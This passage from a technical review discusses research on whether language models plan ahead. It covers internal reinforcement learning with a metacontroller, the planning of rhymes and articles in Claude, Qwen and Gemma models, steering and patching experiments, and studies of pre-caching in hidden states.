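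They call their method internal RL. It removes the encoder, which needs to see the future, and puts a small recurrent policy in its place. Everything else stays fixed. An episode then runs as follows:

1. The policy reads the residual stream and samples a code $z$.
2. The decoder turns $z$ into a matrix $U$.
3. The base model, with $U$ applied to its residual stream, picks a move, and the simulated world returns a new observation.
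4. The switching unit computes $\beta$. If it is below a threshold, the base model makes another move under the same code.
5. Once $\beta$ reaches the threshold, control returns to the policy, which samples a new code.

For the policy, the base model is part of the environment. One of the policy's actions may take the ant through a hundred joint movements. In a full-length episode in the ant world, an ordinary learner has to choose eight torques at each of 500 time steps, or 4,000 numbers in total. A policy that switches at the right moments chooses four codes of eight numbers each, or 32 numbers.

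After each batch of episodes, the researchers compare every episode's total reward $R$ with the batch average $\bar{R}$:

$$A = \frac{R - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R + \delta}$$

Here $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of rewards in the batch and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Each update makes the policy more likely to repeat choices from episodes with positive $A$ and less likely to repeat choices from episodes with negative $A$, with a limit on how much the policy can change at once. This closely follows GRPO, a common method for training language models on problems where only the final answer earns a reward.

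If every episode in a batch fails, every $A$ is zero and the policy learns nothing. The frequency of early successes is therefore crucial.

### How much smaller the search becomes

The grid task requires six subgoals in the right order, out of four possible ones. If each code picked a subgoal uniformly at random and the base model always reached it, a random sequence of six codes would be correct with probability

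$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^6 = \frac{1}{4096}$$

The pretrained model succeeded about once in a million attempts when it sampled its moves one at a time. With batches of 1,024 episodes, that is about one success every thousand batches, compared with an average of one every four batches at the rate above.

Long abstract actions shrink the search only if they usually succeed, because errors multiply. If the model reaches each chosen subgoal with probability $q$, the chance of a fully correct episode is $(q/4)^6$. At 90% reliability, that is about 1 in 7,700. At 40%, it is exactly one in a million, and the advantage is gone.

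The one-in-a-million figure reflects the pretrained model's tendency to repeat familiar transitions, none of which appear in the test. Sampling codes from a Gaussian with no memory removes that bias and also lengthens the actions, so both effects contribute to the gap between 1 in 4,096 and one in a million. The gap might be much smaller on a task with familiar transitions.

### What the baselines rule out

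Internal RL reached a high success rate in both worlds. Each curve shows the median of 30 runs, with three metacontrollers for each of the ten pretrained models. Four alternative methods failed to learn the task within a million episodes.

| Alternative | How it differs from internal RL | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Standard finetuning, GRPO-style | Rewards adjust the base model's individual moves, with no metacontroller | Too few successes to learn from |
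| CompILE | An older method finds the segments from raw observations | No learning |
| Gate fixed at $\beta = 1$ | The policy picks a new code at every step | High success at first, then no improvement |
| Co-training | The base model and metacontroller learn together | Success stayed close to zero |

The result for standard finetuning follows almost directly from the success rate. With one success per million episodes on average, the learner has almost nothing to reinforce. Because the baselines never learned the task, the experiment also can't measure how much faster internal RL is, though Kobayashi and colleagues describe the difference as many orders of magnitude. None of the baselines used a common remedy for sparse rewards, such as a bonus for exploring or a series of gradually longer tasks.

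CompILE, which Kipf and colleagues introduced in 2019, also learns to divide unlabelled demonstrations into segments and assign each a code. It is the fairest comparison with earlier hierarchical methods, although Kobayashi and colleagues had to adapt it. Their version still reads raw observations, and its base model starts from pretrained parameters that can change during training. CompILE's failure is consistent with their claim that a frozen pretrained model is essential, but it differs from their method in several other ways, including a fixed maximum number of segments.

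The version with the gate fixed at 1 is the most informative. The researchers fixed the gate from the start of metacontroller training, so the codes could adapt to changing at every step. This version succeeded fairly often at the beginning, which means that random changes to the residual stream help exploration even when no code lasts longer than one move. Counting sequences of subgoals can't explain that early success. But unlike the full method, this version couldn't build on its successes. The researchers conclude that long actions help with credit assignment, the problem of working out which choices led to the reward.

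*Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The researchers trained hierarchical reinforcement learning agents to play NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game, using a controller that mixes several predefined reward functions to direct lower-level behaviour. They found that the hierarchy helped by increasing exploration, not through long-term reasoning. Their controller chooses among behaviours that people specified through rewards, so the finding doesn't contradict the fixed-gate result. But it suggests that credit assignment may not be the main benefit of a hierarchy in richer environments.

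### The argument about variance

Kobayashi and colleagues support their explanation with a mathematical analysis, but it covers only a narrow comparison. Both learners use the same policy to choose codes and differ only in how they calculate the update. One treats the codes as its actions, as internal RL does, while the other treats the base model's individual moves as its actions and traces their probabilities back through the base model to the code.

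In the simplest case, the policy chooses one code at the start and keeps it for the whole episode. It computes a preferred code $\mu$ and adds random noise $\epsilon$ to explore, so $z = \mu + \epsilon$. With a single reward $r_T$ at the end, the two estimates of how to change $\mu$ are

$$g_{\text{moves}} = r_T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_z \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t, z), \qquad g_{\text{codes}} = r_T\, \epsilon$$

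On average, both estimates point towards codes that earn more reward. If an episode with noise $\epsilon$ succeeded, the right-hand estimate moves the preferred code in the direction of $\epsilon$.

The left-hand estimate adds up one term per move, and each move was partly random. Even with the code held constant, that randomness accumulates, so the variance grows with the length of the episode and the number of values in each action. A learner would need many more episodes to average it out. With the code held constant, the right-hand estimate varies only because the reward varies, and this variation doesn't grow with the length of the episode.

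The right-hand estimate gets noisier as codes get longer, since $\epsilon$ has one random number for each number in the code. The left-hand estimate uses how the base model responds to the code and can avoid this noise. Internal RL therefore has the advantage when codes contain few numbers and each code lasts a long time. The eight-number codes and the ant's long walks fit this description well.

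The argument assumes that the metacontroller has already found good codes, and its variance calculation covers only one switch. It doesn't directly analyse standard finetuning, which has no codes. The failure with the gate fixed at 1 is consistent with the argument, since a policy that picks a new code at every step again has to work out which of many random choices mattered. But the researchers don't report measuring the variance in their experiments.

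### How reliably a single code works

A separate test in the ant world measures how reliably individual codes lead to particular subgoals. The researchers ran the ant with randomly sampled codes on a handful of boards and noted which code was active whenever the ant visited a particular colour. They then used that code in new situations. A code that means "go to blue" should send the ant to blue from anywhere.

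When they switched on a code at step 30 of an episode, often while the ant was already walking somewhere else, the ant reached the intended colour 36% of the time, compared with 23% without the code. For a transition that never occurs in training, from colour 0 to colour 1, the right code raised the success rate from 10% to 24%.

The codes clearly have an effect outside the context they came from, including on a missing transition. But the ant still missed its target about two times in three in the first test and three times in four in the second. The conditions were hard, because the experts in the training data rarely turned back halfway, and a code could end up in the collection just because the ant crossed one colour on its way to another. Even so, the codes are far from being clean commands that work on any board.

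They also suggest that internal RL must do more than find the right order. With 36% reliability per subgoal, four correct choices in a row would succeed less than 2% of the time, yet the trained policies did much better. Since a code is a point in a continuous space, the policy can presumably adjust it to find a more reliable version of "go to blue". It can also choose codes when the ant has just finished something else, whereas the collected codes were not adjusted or timed in this way.

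### Where the result depends on the setup

The metacontroller strengthens the evidence on recombination and causing behaviour, because it finds usable settings without labels. The results on persistence and endings depend on both the metacontroller and the base model. The base model can turn one setting into a long walk, but the metacontroller stores that setting, and its switching unit controls when to drop it. The base model has no such unit, and these experiments don't show that it commits to a subgoal in any comparable way on its own.

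The metacontroller also needs unusually clean recordings. It was much more sensitive to random moves than the base model was, and its codes improved as the demonstrations got closer to optimal. For the ant, the researchers therefore generated a special set of recordings in which the expert always took its average action instead of sampling one. For the grid, they used experts that made no random moves. Equivalent human text would be hard to find. Worked solutions to mathematics problems might be one option, but even good solutions contain asides and corrections.

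The researchers trained the metacontroller without labels, but rewards influenced which metacontroller they used. For each method, they tried several learning rates and training settings, including different values of $\alpha$, and kept the combination with the best median score on the final task. They tuned the baselines the same way, so this doesn't obviously favour internal RL, but the headline scores come from settings picked for those scores. This is less worrying because a wide range of $\alpha$ values worked well in the rate-distortion analysis.

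For some of the ant-world results, the researchers divide the learners' success rates by the expert's. The expert completed only 70% of episodes on the final task, even with arrows showing it the way, so a plotted score of 100% would mean that the ant succeeded in 70% of episodes.

Each world also has just one final sequence, although the board changes between episodes. A policy that has mastered A-B-C-D-A-B has learned one new combination of old routines, but not how to work out from an instruction or a problem which routines to use, which a language model would need to do.

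### Attempts to repeat and extend the work

The only replication so far appears to be informal. According to ecosyste.ms' *metacontroller*, a catalogue entry for an open-source version of the code, an independent programmer set up the project on 27 December 2025. The package's PyPI page, *metacontroller*, credits a contributor, Diego Calanzone, with reproducing interpretable segmentation in BabyAI, a different grid world. It reports no figures and no reproduction of the gains from internal RL. The package also includes an optional extra loss, borrowed from another architecture, that isn't in the original method. It would be useful to know whether the replication used this loss, since neat segments would be less surprising if the model had been pushed towards a particular rate of switching.

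As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a test of the metacontroller on a pretrained language model or a critique of the original experiments. Several papers from 2026 do apply parts of the idea to language models.

*Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy to steer a language model by selecting sparse features to add to its residual stream. The policy looks only at the current activation and chooses again at every token, like a metacontroller with its gate fixed at 1. *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* (2026) is closer to the metacontroller in how it gets its actions. It learns a set of codes without labels for a model that handles images and text, then uses reinforcement learning to choose among them. But it also picks a code at every token, so each choice lasts only one token.

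At the other extreme, many steering methods add one fixed vector to the residual stream for an entire answer. *Internalizing LLM Reasoning via Discovery and Replay of Latent Actions* (2026) argues that this works badly for multi-step reasoning because the most useful direction changes as the model moves between phases of a problem. If that is right, a language model would benefit from a setting that lasts for one phase and then changes. The metacontroller is designed to find such settings, but the argument doesn't show that it would succeed.

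*HiPER* (2026) builds a two-level hierarchy into language-model agents, with a subgoal above and an action below at each turn. This may well be the more practical way to improve an agent, since nobody has to discover the subgoals inside the network first. But it leaves open whether a language model's own activations contain settings that could serve as subgoals.

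## Words chosen ahead: articles and rhymes

The smallest candidate for such a setting is a single word that a language model represents before writing it. Rhyming couplets are a convenient place to look for one, because the second line has to end with a particular sound and still make sense. A model could write the line word by word and choose a rhyme only at the end, but by then no rhyming word may fit. Or it could choose the rhyming word first and write the line to lead up to it.

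### "Rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. When they asked for a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They then used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to trace which internal features had contributed to "rabbit". Unlike the transcoders described earlier, it lets one feature contribute to the outputs of many layers.

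An important part of the path to the last word ran through the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. There, features for the sound of "it" had activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, with features for the sound and features for the topic combining at the last word.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model ended its line with "a powerful habit". When they injected a "green" feature taken from another poem, it ended with "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it". The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like" through features that usually precede comparisons. Without the "rabbit" features, the model left out the comparison.

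Lindsey and colleagues also injected the "rabbit" and "green" features into 25 other poems. The model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One line they list as a success for "rabbit" ends with "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

This is good evidence that Claude sometimes plans a word, but weak evidence about how often. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the others, the model may have had no plan, or the transcoder may have failed to capture it. They also say their tracing method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment because Claude's weights aren't public.

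### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen turned the Claude result into a definition with two conditions. Suppose a model has read $n$ tokens. It plans for a word or concept $t$ if it has an internal representation that

1. causes it to produce $t$ at some position $n+k$, with $k > 1$ (forward planning), and
2. causes it to produce a context that licenses $t$, meaning words that $t$ can properly follow (backward planning).

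Their example of the difference is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later, which would be forward planning. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation of Austin doesn't influence that word.

The second condition makes a planned word resemble an abstract action, because an option governs the steps leading to its subgoal. A representation that fixes only the last word has no control over the words before it.

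### "An accountant"

The shortest possible plan covers two words. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to take the next word into account when it chooses between "a" and "an". Hanna and Ameisen used another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, to generate such descriptions, then filtered them by hand and rewrote some. They gave the resulting 458 descriptions to five of Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models, which ranged from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

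The answer takes "a" in 353 of the descriptions, so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen therefore measured recall for each article separately. Every model wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Only the 14B model passed 80% for "an". The 4B and 8B models scored lower, and the 0.6B and 1.7B models always wrote "a".

The smaller models could often work out the coming noun but didn't use it to choose the word before it. When the researchers supplied the correct article, even these models produced the expected noun fairly often. A similar task, with sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left", shows the problem more clearly, because the smaller models got the subtraction right and still wrote "there are 1 dog".

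Some features that stood for the planned noun were already active at "is". Setting them to zero made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five made the models much better at it. Neither change had much effect on cases that called for "a". This makes sense if "a" is the default and the model needs information about the noun only to override it. Multiplying the features by five also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which suggests that they have the same mechanism but don't activate it reliably. They had far fewer planning features active when they got "an" wrong than when they got it right.

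The "accountant" feature might also produce this result by raising the probability of "an" directly. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features again while freezing all the others, so that only the direct route to the output remained. The effects became much weaker, and boosting the planning features now did harm about as often as good. Most of their influence therefore seems to pass through other features that promote "an" when a suitable noun is coming.

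A sceptic could also say that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, so that choosing "an" is just starting to write it. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the same kind of mechanism appears in "there is 1 dog left", where "is 1" is a much less plausible unit. They also found some evidence in Chinese, where the noun determines a measure word that comes before it, like "head" in "three head of cattle". Swapping the features for one noun with those for another produced the expected measure word in up to 52% of cases, though they used only ten sentences.

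The ability is inconsistent, however. On Spanish nouns, no model chose the feminine article "la" correctly more than 60% of the time, and the interventions had little effect because the models had few planning features to change. Boosting the English planning features in ordinary stories often made a model write the planned noun, but seldom with "a" or "an" before it. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan case by case, starting with common patterns, and have no general planning mechanism.

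### Rhymes in Qwen-3

Couplets require a model to look further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 opening lines on 43 topics and had the Qwen-3 models write the second lines. The 14B model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time.

They then found features that represented the rhyme at the end of the first line. They multiplied those features by −3 and added the features for a different rhyme at seven times their usual strength. In the 8B and 14B models, about 40% of the lines then ended with the new rhyme. This satisfies the first condition, since changing the rhyme features at the end of one line changed a word at the end of the next.

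To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from each steered line and from the original line, then asked the model to fill in the missing word while they steered it towards the new rhyme. If the model had planned the steered line around that rhyme, it should have produced the rhyme more often when completing that line, but it did so about equally often for both. Steering changed the wording of the line in the larger models, but the new wording was not clearly a better fit for the new rhyme.

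Tracing the features showed how a model can rhyme without much planning. When the model starts the second line, there is little sign that it has chosen a rhyme. A few words before the end, features that track the approaching end of a line of poetry become active, and attention retrieves the rhyme from the first line. Suppressing these features made the larger models rhyme less than 20% of the time on couplets they had previously rhymed every time. Boosting them made the rhyme appear more than two words earlier, and sometimes produced several rhymes in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

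For a few couplets, the larger models did have features for a specific coming word, usually one that completes a short phrase. A "night" feature was active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features while the models continued fragments of simple children's stories. Boosting the "night" feature changed one continuation from a girl following a cat to her seeing a cat "in the night", and boosting a "dream" feature produced "a recurring dream". But even in the 14B model, at most 10% of the outputs contained the feature's word, made sense and adapted the preceding words to it.

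Forward planning thus develops earlier than backward planning, and the way these models are trained may be one reason. In pretraining, a model predicts each token of an existing text from the true tokens before it. If it gives "an" too low a probability, its loss rises at that token, but it then predicts "accountant" from the real "an" and never has to continue from a mistaken "a". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models trained by reinforcement learning on their own output may face more pressure to plan, because they have to continue from their own earlier choices. They didn't test this, but it is a reason to expect less hierarchy from next-token prediction than from training on whole answers.

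### Improvisation in a smaller model

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) gives criteria for detecting planning that can be applied largely automatically to any text. A feature must promote a later word, meaning that the word ranks near the top when the feature's direction is converted into output tokens. Suppressing the feature must then change the next token, change at least one token on the way to the later word, and remove the later word from the output. The paper leaves a case undecided if the later word already appears in the prompt or if suppression produces nonsense.

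They gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, which replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met both criteria. The features that promoted "habit" had an effect only at the last word, where features for sounds such as "et" combined with features for compulsion that "had to grab" had activated. This is the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in Claude, and it produced a good rhyme, so a successful rhyme is not evidence of a plan.

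The same model did meet the criteria on some short Python problems, although it switched between planning and improvising, even from one token to the next. In one problem, it had to write a program that sorts pairs of values by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature promoting "1" was active before the model wrote the comma before the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

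These criteria are strict about causes, but they don't require the later word to fit better because of the words before it. A feature could promote the comma directly and also happen to promote "1". Suppressing that feature would lead the model to close the bracket, and the "1" would disappear along with the rest of the sorting rule. Hanna and Ameisen's direct-effect control addresses this possibility for articles, and a similar control would strengthen the Python result. In the sorting example, the earliest relevant feature is in the first layer, where the model has combined little information across the text. A learned association between sorting and the number 1 could explain that feature at least as well as a plan.

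Nainani and colleagues also compared the instruction-tuned model with its base version, which had only been pretrained. On problems that the tuned model solved, the base model handled the improvised parts reliably but did worse where the tuned model had planned. The base model still planned, so they conclude that tuning refined an ability that pretraining had already produced. Hanna and Ameisen's results are more mixed, with the base models doing slightly better than the tuned ones at choosing "an" but much worse at choosing "is".

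### Where the rhyme is stored

The Claude experiment found a representation of the planned word at the line break and showed that the model used it. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested these two findings separately in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Ma and Rui call a place in the network a planning site if replacing the activation there substantially redirects the rhyme.

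They first trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word from activations at the line break and at the tokens after it. In the largest model of each family, the line-break probe clearly beat the one at the start of the second line. In Gemma-3, this gap grew steadily with model size, from 0.11 at 1B to 0.38 at 27B. For Qwen3 and Llama-3 models up to 8B, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

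Activation patching gave very different results. In one test, the researchers ran a model on a line ending in "fright" and replaced an activation with the corresponding one from a version ending in "fear". If the model then wrote "and hoped that someone would appear", the patch had changed the rhyme. They used five such pairs of lines and generated 20 continuations for each. The table shows the share of continuations that switched to the other rhyme when the researchers replaced the activations in every layer at one position.

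| Model | Patch at the last word of the first line | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only one of the 14 models with a clear effect at the line break. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe could read the rhyme there, but the models evidently got it from the rhyme word itself, so the state at the line break passes the decoding test but not the causal one. Ma and Rui suggest that, through attention, the line break may pick up information that no later computation uses.

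Patching one layer at a time showed that in Gemma-3-27B, unlike the other models, the position where a patch redirects the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break. In the early layers, patching the last word redirected the rhyme and patching the line break did nothing. The line break's effect overtook the last word's around layer 30 and peaked in layer 33, where patching it redirected 63% of continuations (95% interval 48% to 78%). By then the model has apparently copied the rhyme to the line break, so patching the last word comes too late to change it. The interval is wide because the result rests on five pairs of lines, whose individual rates ranged from 40% to 90%.

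The researchers then looked for the attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, that do the copying. They ranked heads by how strongly they attend from the line break to the last word, and patched the top-ranked heads at the same time. Patching up to three had almost no effect, but patching five redirected 46% of continuations.

For a stricter test, they isolated the path from the last word through these heads. They first ran the model with only the last word's activation replaced and recorded what the five heads added at the line break. They then inserted only those outputs into an otherwise unchanged run. This redirected 57% of continuations, which is 90% of the effect of replacing the whole vector. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

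These experiments provide little evidence about backward planning. The listed prompts already contain the first words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the patch could not have changed how the line began. Ma and Rui also did not measure whether the remaining words led up to the new rhyme.

### Steering 23 models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, did measure this, in 23 open models of between 1B and 32B. They used steering vectors, which are cheaper to make than transcoders. To push a model from one rhyme to another, they averaged its activations over 85 lines with each ending, subtracted one average from the other, and added 1.5 times the difference at a single token:

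$$s = 1.5\,\big(\bar{x}_{\text{new rhyme}} - \bar{x}_{\text{old rhyme}}\big)$$

Adding this vector at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. In most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as a correct rhyme did without steering. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed. Without steering, Gemma-2-9B followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

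To test whether a second line leads up to its rhyme, the researchers removed that line's last word, hid the first line and asked the model to fill the gap. Only the wording of the second line could then favour a particular rhyme. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance would predict. For lines written under steering, the models produced the new rhyme at a similar rate.

Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal in these models, which seems to contradict Hanna and Ameisen's finding of no strong backward planning in couplets. The difference between the tests may explain much of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering towards the new rhyme, so the model was pushed strongly towards it whatever the second line said. The hidden-line test removes that push and can detect weaker effects, but it doesn't measure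 how early the wording starts to change. "Bathed in a golden" makes "light" likely, and a model could begin that phrase only a few words before the end, much like the short phrases Hanna and Ameisen found.

Lines that end in "-ight" are more often about night and light than other lines are, so the averaged steering vector may capture some subject matter as well as sound. Steering could then produce a line about light, which would favour the rhyme even if the model had not planned it.

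The researchers also steered models from one answer to another on questions answered with a single noun, such as "an eye" or "a heart", and the choice of article shifted in all 23 models. This is weaker evidence than Hanna and Ameisen's because the two sets of questions call for different articles, so the steering vector might carry the article directly.

A small follow-up on Gemma-3-27B has a better control. For a question about seven keys, four of them lost, the correct continuation of "Now there" is "are 3". Steering towards the answer 1 made the model write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When the researchers inserted "is" into the text instead of steering, the model never wrote "1" next, so the steering must have affected the number other than through the verb.

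### Why Claude and the open models differ

The experiments disagree partly because they change different things. Patching the last word of a line is close to editing the prompt. If the model processes "fear" where the text has "fright", it will rhyme with "fear", even if it doesn't choose the rhyme until the end of the next line. The line break is more informative because it has no sound of its own, so any rhyme information found there was added by the model.

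A stored rhyme only constrains the last word, whereas Claude's "rabbit" feature represents one particular word that satisfies the constraint. Maar and colleagues tried to steer two open models between "night" and "light", which rhyme. They could shift the probability of a given word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B, which was a weaker effect than when they steered between rhymes. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge only in larger models.

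The studies also differ in how they chose their examples. The researchers selected a successful couplet to trace in Claude, while the results for open models are mostly averages over many lines. Maar and colleagues point out that the Claude study didn't analyse activations at the last word of the first line, so Claude may use that position as well as the line break. Gemma-3-27B uses both. It still rhymed well when they blocked attention to either one, and failed only when they blocked both.

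Size doesn't fully explain where models represent the rhyme. Within the Gemma-3 family, only the largest model, Gemma-3-27B, clearly uses the line break, but Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large and doesn't. Maar and colleagues also found a strong effect at the line break in Gemma-2-9B, which Ma and Rui hadn't tested, so a model doesn't need 27 billion parameters to do this. Anthropic hasn't published the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so it is hard to place in any trend.

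Both open models with a strong effect at the line break are Gemma models, which suggests that something in their design or training is responsible. Tokenization may be part of the explanation, since Gemma-3 splits a comma and the line break after it into two tokens, while Qwen3 and Llama-3 merge them. It can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma-3-12B also splits them and showed no effect. Ma and Rui leave the question open.

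The findings are compatible if all these models carry rhyme information forward from the first line, a few of them copy it to the line break, and Claude sometimes also selects candidate words there. The claim about Claude is the least certain because it rests on one closed model. An obvious next test would be to search Gemma-3-27B for features like "rabbit", but Hanna and Ameisen note that few transcoders exist for large open models.

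### What a planned word lacks

Claude's planned word does well on the first two of the five tests, since researchers can read the word from the activations and change the line by changing the word. Persistence is less straightforward, because the "rabbit" features are active only at the line break, and steering with them at any other token had no effect. Claude apparently stores the word once and retrieves it through attention at later tokens, rather than renewing the plan as it writes.

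Maar and colleagues traced this kind of retrieval in Gemma-2-9B. Two attention heads attend to the end of the first line from every token of the second line, but they have a significant effect only at certain points, usually near its end. In the four couplets the team analysed, replacing the output of these two heads alone reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect.

A stored word that the model retrieves when needed can still count as persistent, but only for a short span. The plan lasts for one seven-word line in the carrot couplet and for two words in "an accountant". By comparison, the labelled controllers that Kobayashi and colleagues fitted to their grid and ant models could direct a whole walk to a coloured cell.

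There is suggestive evidence that models represent when a plan ends. In Gemma-2-9B, a sparse feature for words that rhyme with "night" is active at the line break after the first line of a couplet but not after the second, when no further rhyme is due. Qwen-3 has separate features that track the end of a line. Suppressing them after the model had completed its rhyme made it continue the line, and boosting them ended the line early. These features work somewhat like the termination condition of an option, but they track the shape of the poem, and nobody has shown that reaching the planned word clears the plan.

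Claude does better than one might expect on the fifth test, recombination. The same "green" feature worked in unrelated poems, and the model wrote different words leading up to "green" each time. This resembles an option, where one choice produces different steps depending on the situation. But the test also requires putting several such choices in a new order, and a couplet has only one rhyme to plan.

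A manager also commits to one goal and picks another when that one is done. Claude had both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, and it switched to "habit" when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", so it seems to have kept several candidates available rather than committed to one. There are levels in a sense, because the rhyme activates the candidate words, which then influence the wording of the second line. But the rhyme and the candidates are all active before that line begins, so this is a hierarchy of abstraction within the network, not one in which a slower state directs a series of faster ones.

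A longer poem would test that better. In a four-line verse with alternating rhymes, a model has to write a line with a different ending before it returns to the first rhyme. A manager-like state would represent the rhyme scheme for the whole verse and select a new target word at each line break. Changing that state should change the endings of several lines, even if the experimenter held the words between them fixed.

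## How much of the coming text the hidden state contains

A planned rhyme is a single word, but researchers have also tried to use a model's activations to predict more of the coming text, from the next few tokens to the length and content of a whole answer. A manager-like state would have to cover these longer spans. Results for them are harder to interpret, because anyone who reads a prompt can guess a good deal about the answer.

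### Four tokens ahead

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to predict up to four tokens of a model's output from the hidden state at a single position. They used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. For example, GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City", and they wanted to know whether the state at "in" already contains "York".

The researchers tried linear probes. They also transplanted the hidden state into the model while it was processing an unrelated prompt, to see whether the model would continue as it had in the original context. The unrelated prompt was either an ordinary phrase, such as a polite request to hear more about something, or ten artificial vectors optimised to make the model produce the coming tokens.

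The optimised vectors worked best. For the token after next ("York" in the example), this method matched the model's own output more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a bigram baseline, which relies only on how often one token follows another. Accuracy for this token peaked in the middle layers, whereas accuracy for the next token peaked in the last layer.

The 48% probably overstates how much the single state contains. To predict "York", the researchers gave the model both the transplanted state and the token in between, "New", which makes "York" much easier to guess. The linear probes did not get that token, and in layer 14 they were right only about 25% of the time, though a linear function may also miss information that is there. The test also covered only positions where GPT-J had correctly predicted the next token of the real text, which favours predictable passages. The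 transplant method predicted the token after that correctly 95% of the time when GPT-J was at least 90% confident in its next token, but only 26% of the time when its confidence was below 30%.

### Stored on purpose or useful by accident

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) try to separate two reasons a hidden state can contain information about later tokens. In what they call pre-caching, the model computes something at one position that doesn't help predict the next token but will help with later ones. In what they call breadcrumbs, the model computes only what it needs for the next token, and this happens to be useful later too.

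Next-token training does encourage pre-caching, despite its name. Later positions use attention to read the states at earlier ones, so the loss at a later position also affects how the model learns to compute the earlier states. If $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ stands for the model's parameters as used at position $i$, the gradient for a text of $n$ tokens is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

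The terms with $j = i$ improve the immediate prediction, while those with $j > i$ adjust the computation at position $i$ to improve a later prediction. Wu and his co-authors trained "myopic" models without the $j > i$ terms. If a myopic model does much worse than an ordinary one on a task, pre-caching must be valuable for that task.

They first built a task that a small model can hardly do without it. At each position $n$, the model receives a random number $x_n$ and usually just has to repeat it. With probability $p$, it instead has to output

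$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i})$$

A two-layer model struggles to compute ten sines at once, so it does better if it computes each sine when the number arrives and stores it. With $p = 0.3$, the ordinary model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, while always answering zero gives an error of 1.26. The ordinary model learned to store the sines even with $p = 0.01$, when about nine in ten of them are never needed.

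The task also makes the probing results unusually clear. Because $x$ and $\sin(10x)$ have almost no linear correlation, a linear probe can't compute the sine from $x$ alone. If the sine can be read from the hidden state with a linear probe, the model must have computed it. With natural text, it is rarely this easy to separate what the model has computed from what the probe could compute.

On natural text, pre-caching mattered much less. Wu and colleagues trained models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture on 64-token passages. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40, while a version that couldn't use earlier tokens reached 5.33. The myopic model therefore got about 94% of the reduction in loss that the ordinary model got from context.

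The gap grew with model size across the Pythia family of open models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers continued training these models from existing checkpoints, so part of the gap may reflect how hard it is for a model to adjust to a new training rule. Passages of 64 tokens also leave little room for planning a whole paragraph.

But pre-caching differs from planning. Storing a sine doesn't commit the model to any particular output. The "accountant" feature in Qwen-3 fits Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning, yet it would count as a breadcrumb because it helps the model choose "an" as the next word. Myopic training would still encourage a model to learn such a feature, so the small gap on natural text doesn't rule out this kind of planning.

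### Compressing hidden states into codes

A probe can only test for a property that a researcher has chosen in advance. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tried to measure how far ahead a model's computation reaches without choosing such a property. They trained separate small GPT-style models on different kinds of data, then compressed the hidden states with a vector-quantised autoencoder.

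The method works as follows:

1. An encoder network reads the hidden states for the whole prefix, meaning the text before the model starts writing, and turns them into one vector.
2. The program replaces this vector with the nearest of 256 vectors in a learned codebook. The number of that entry is the prefix's code.
3. During training, a decoder network tries to reconstruct the original states from the codebook vector, which pushes the codes to preserve the main differences between prefixes.
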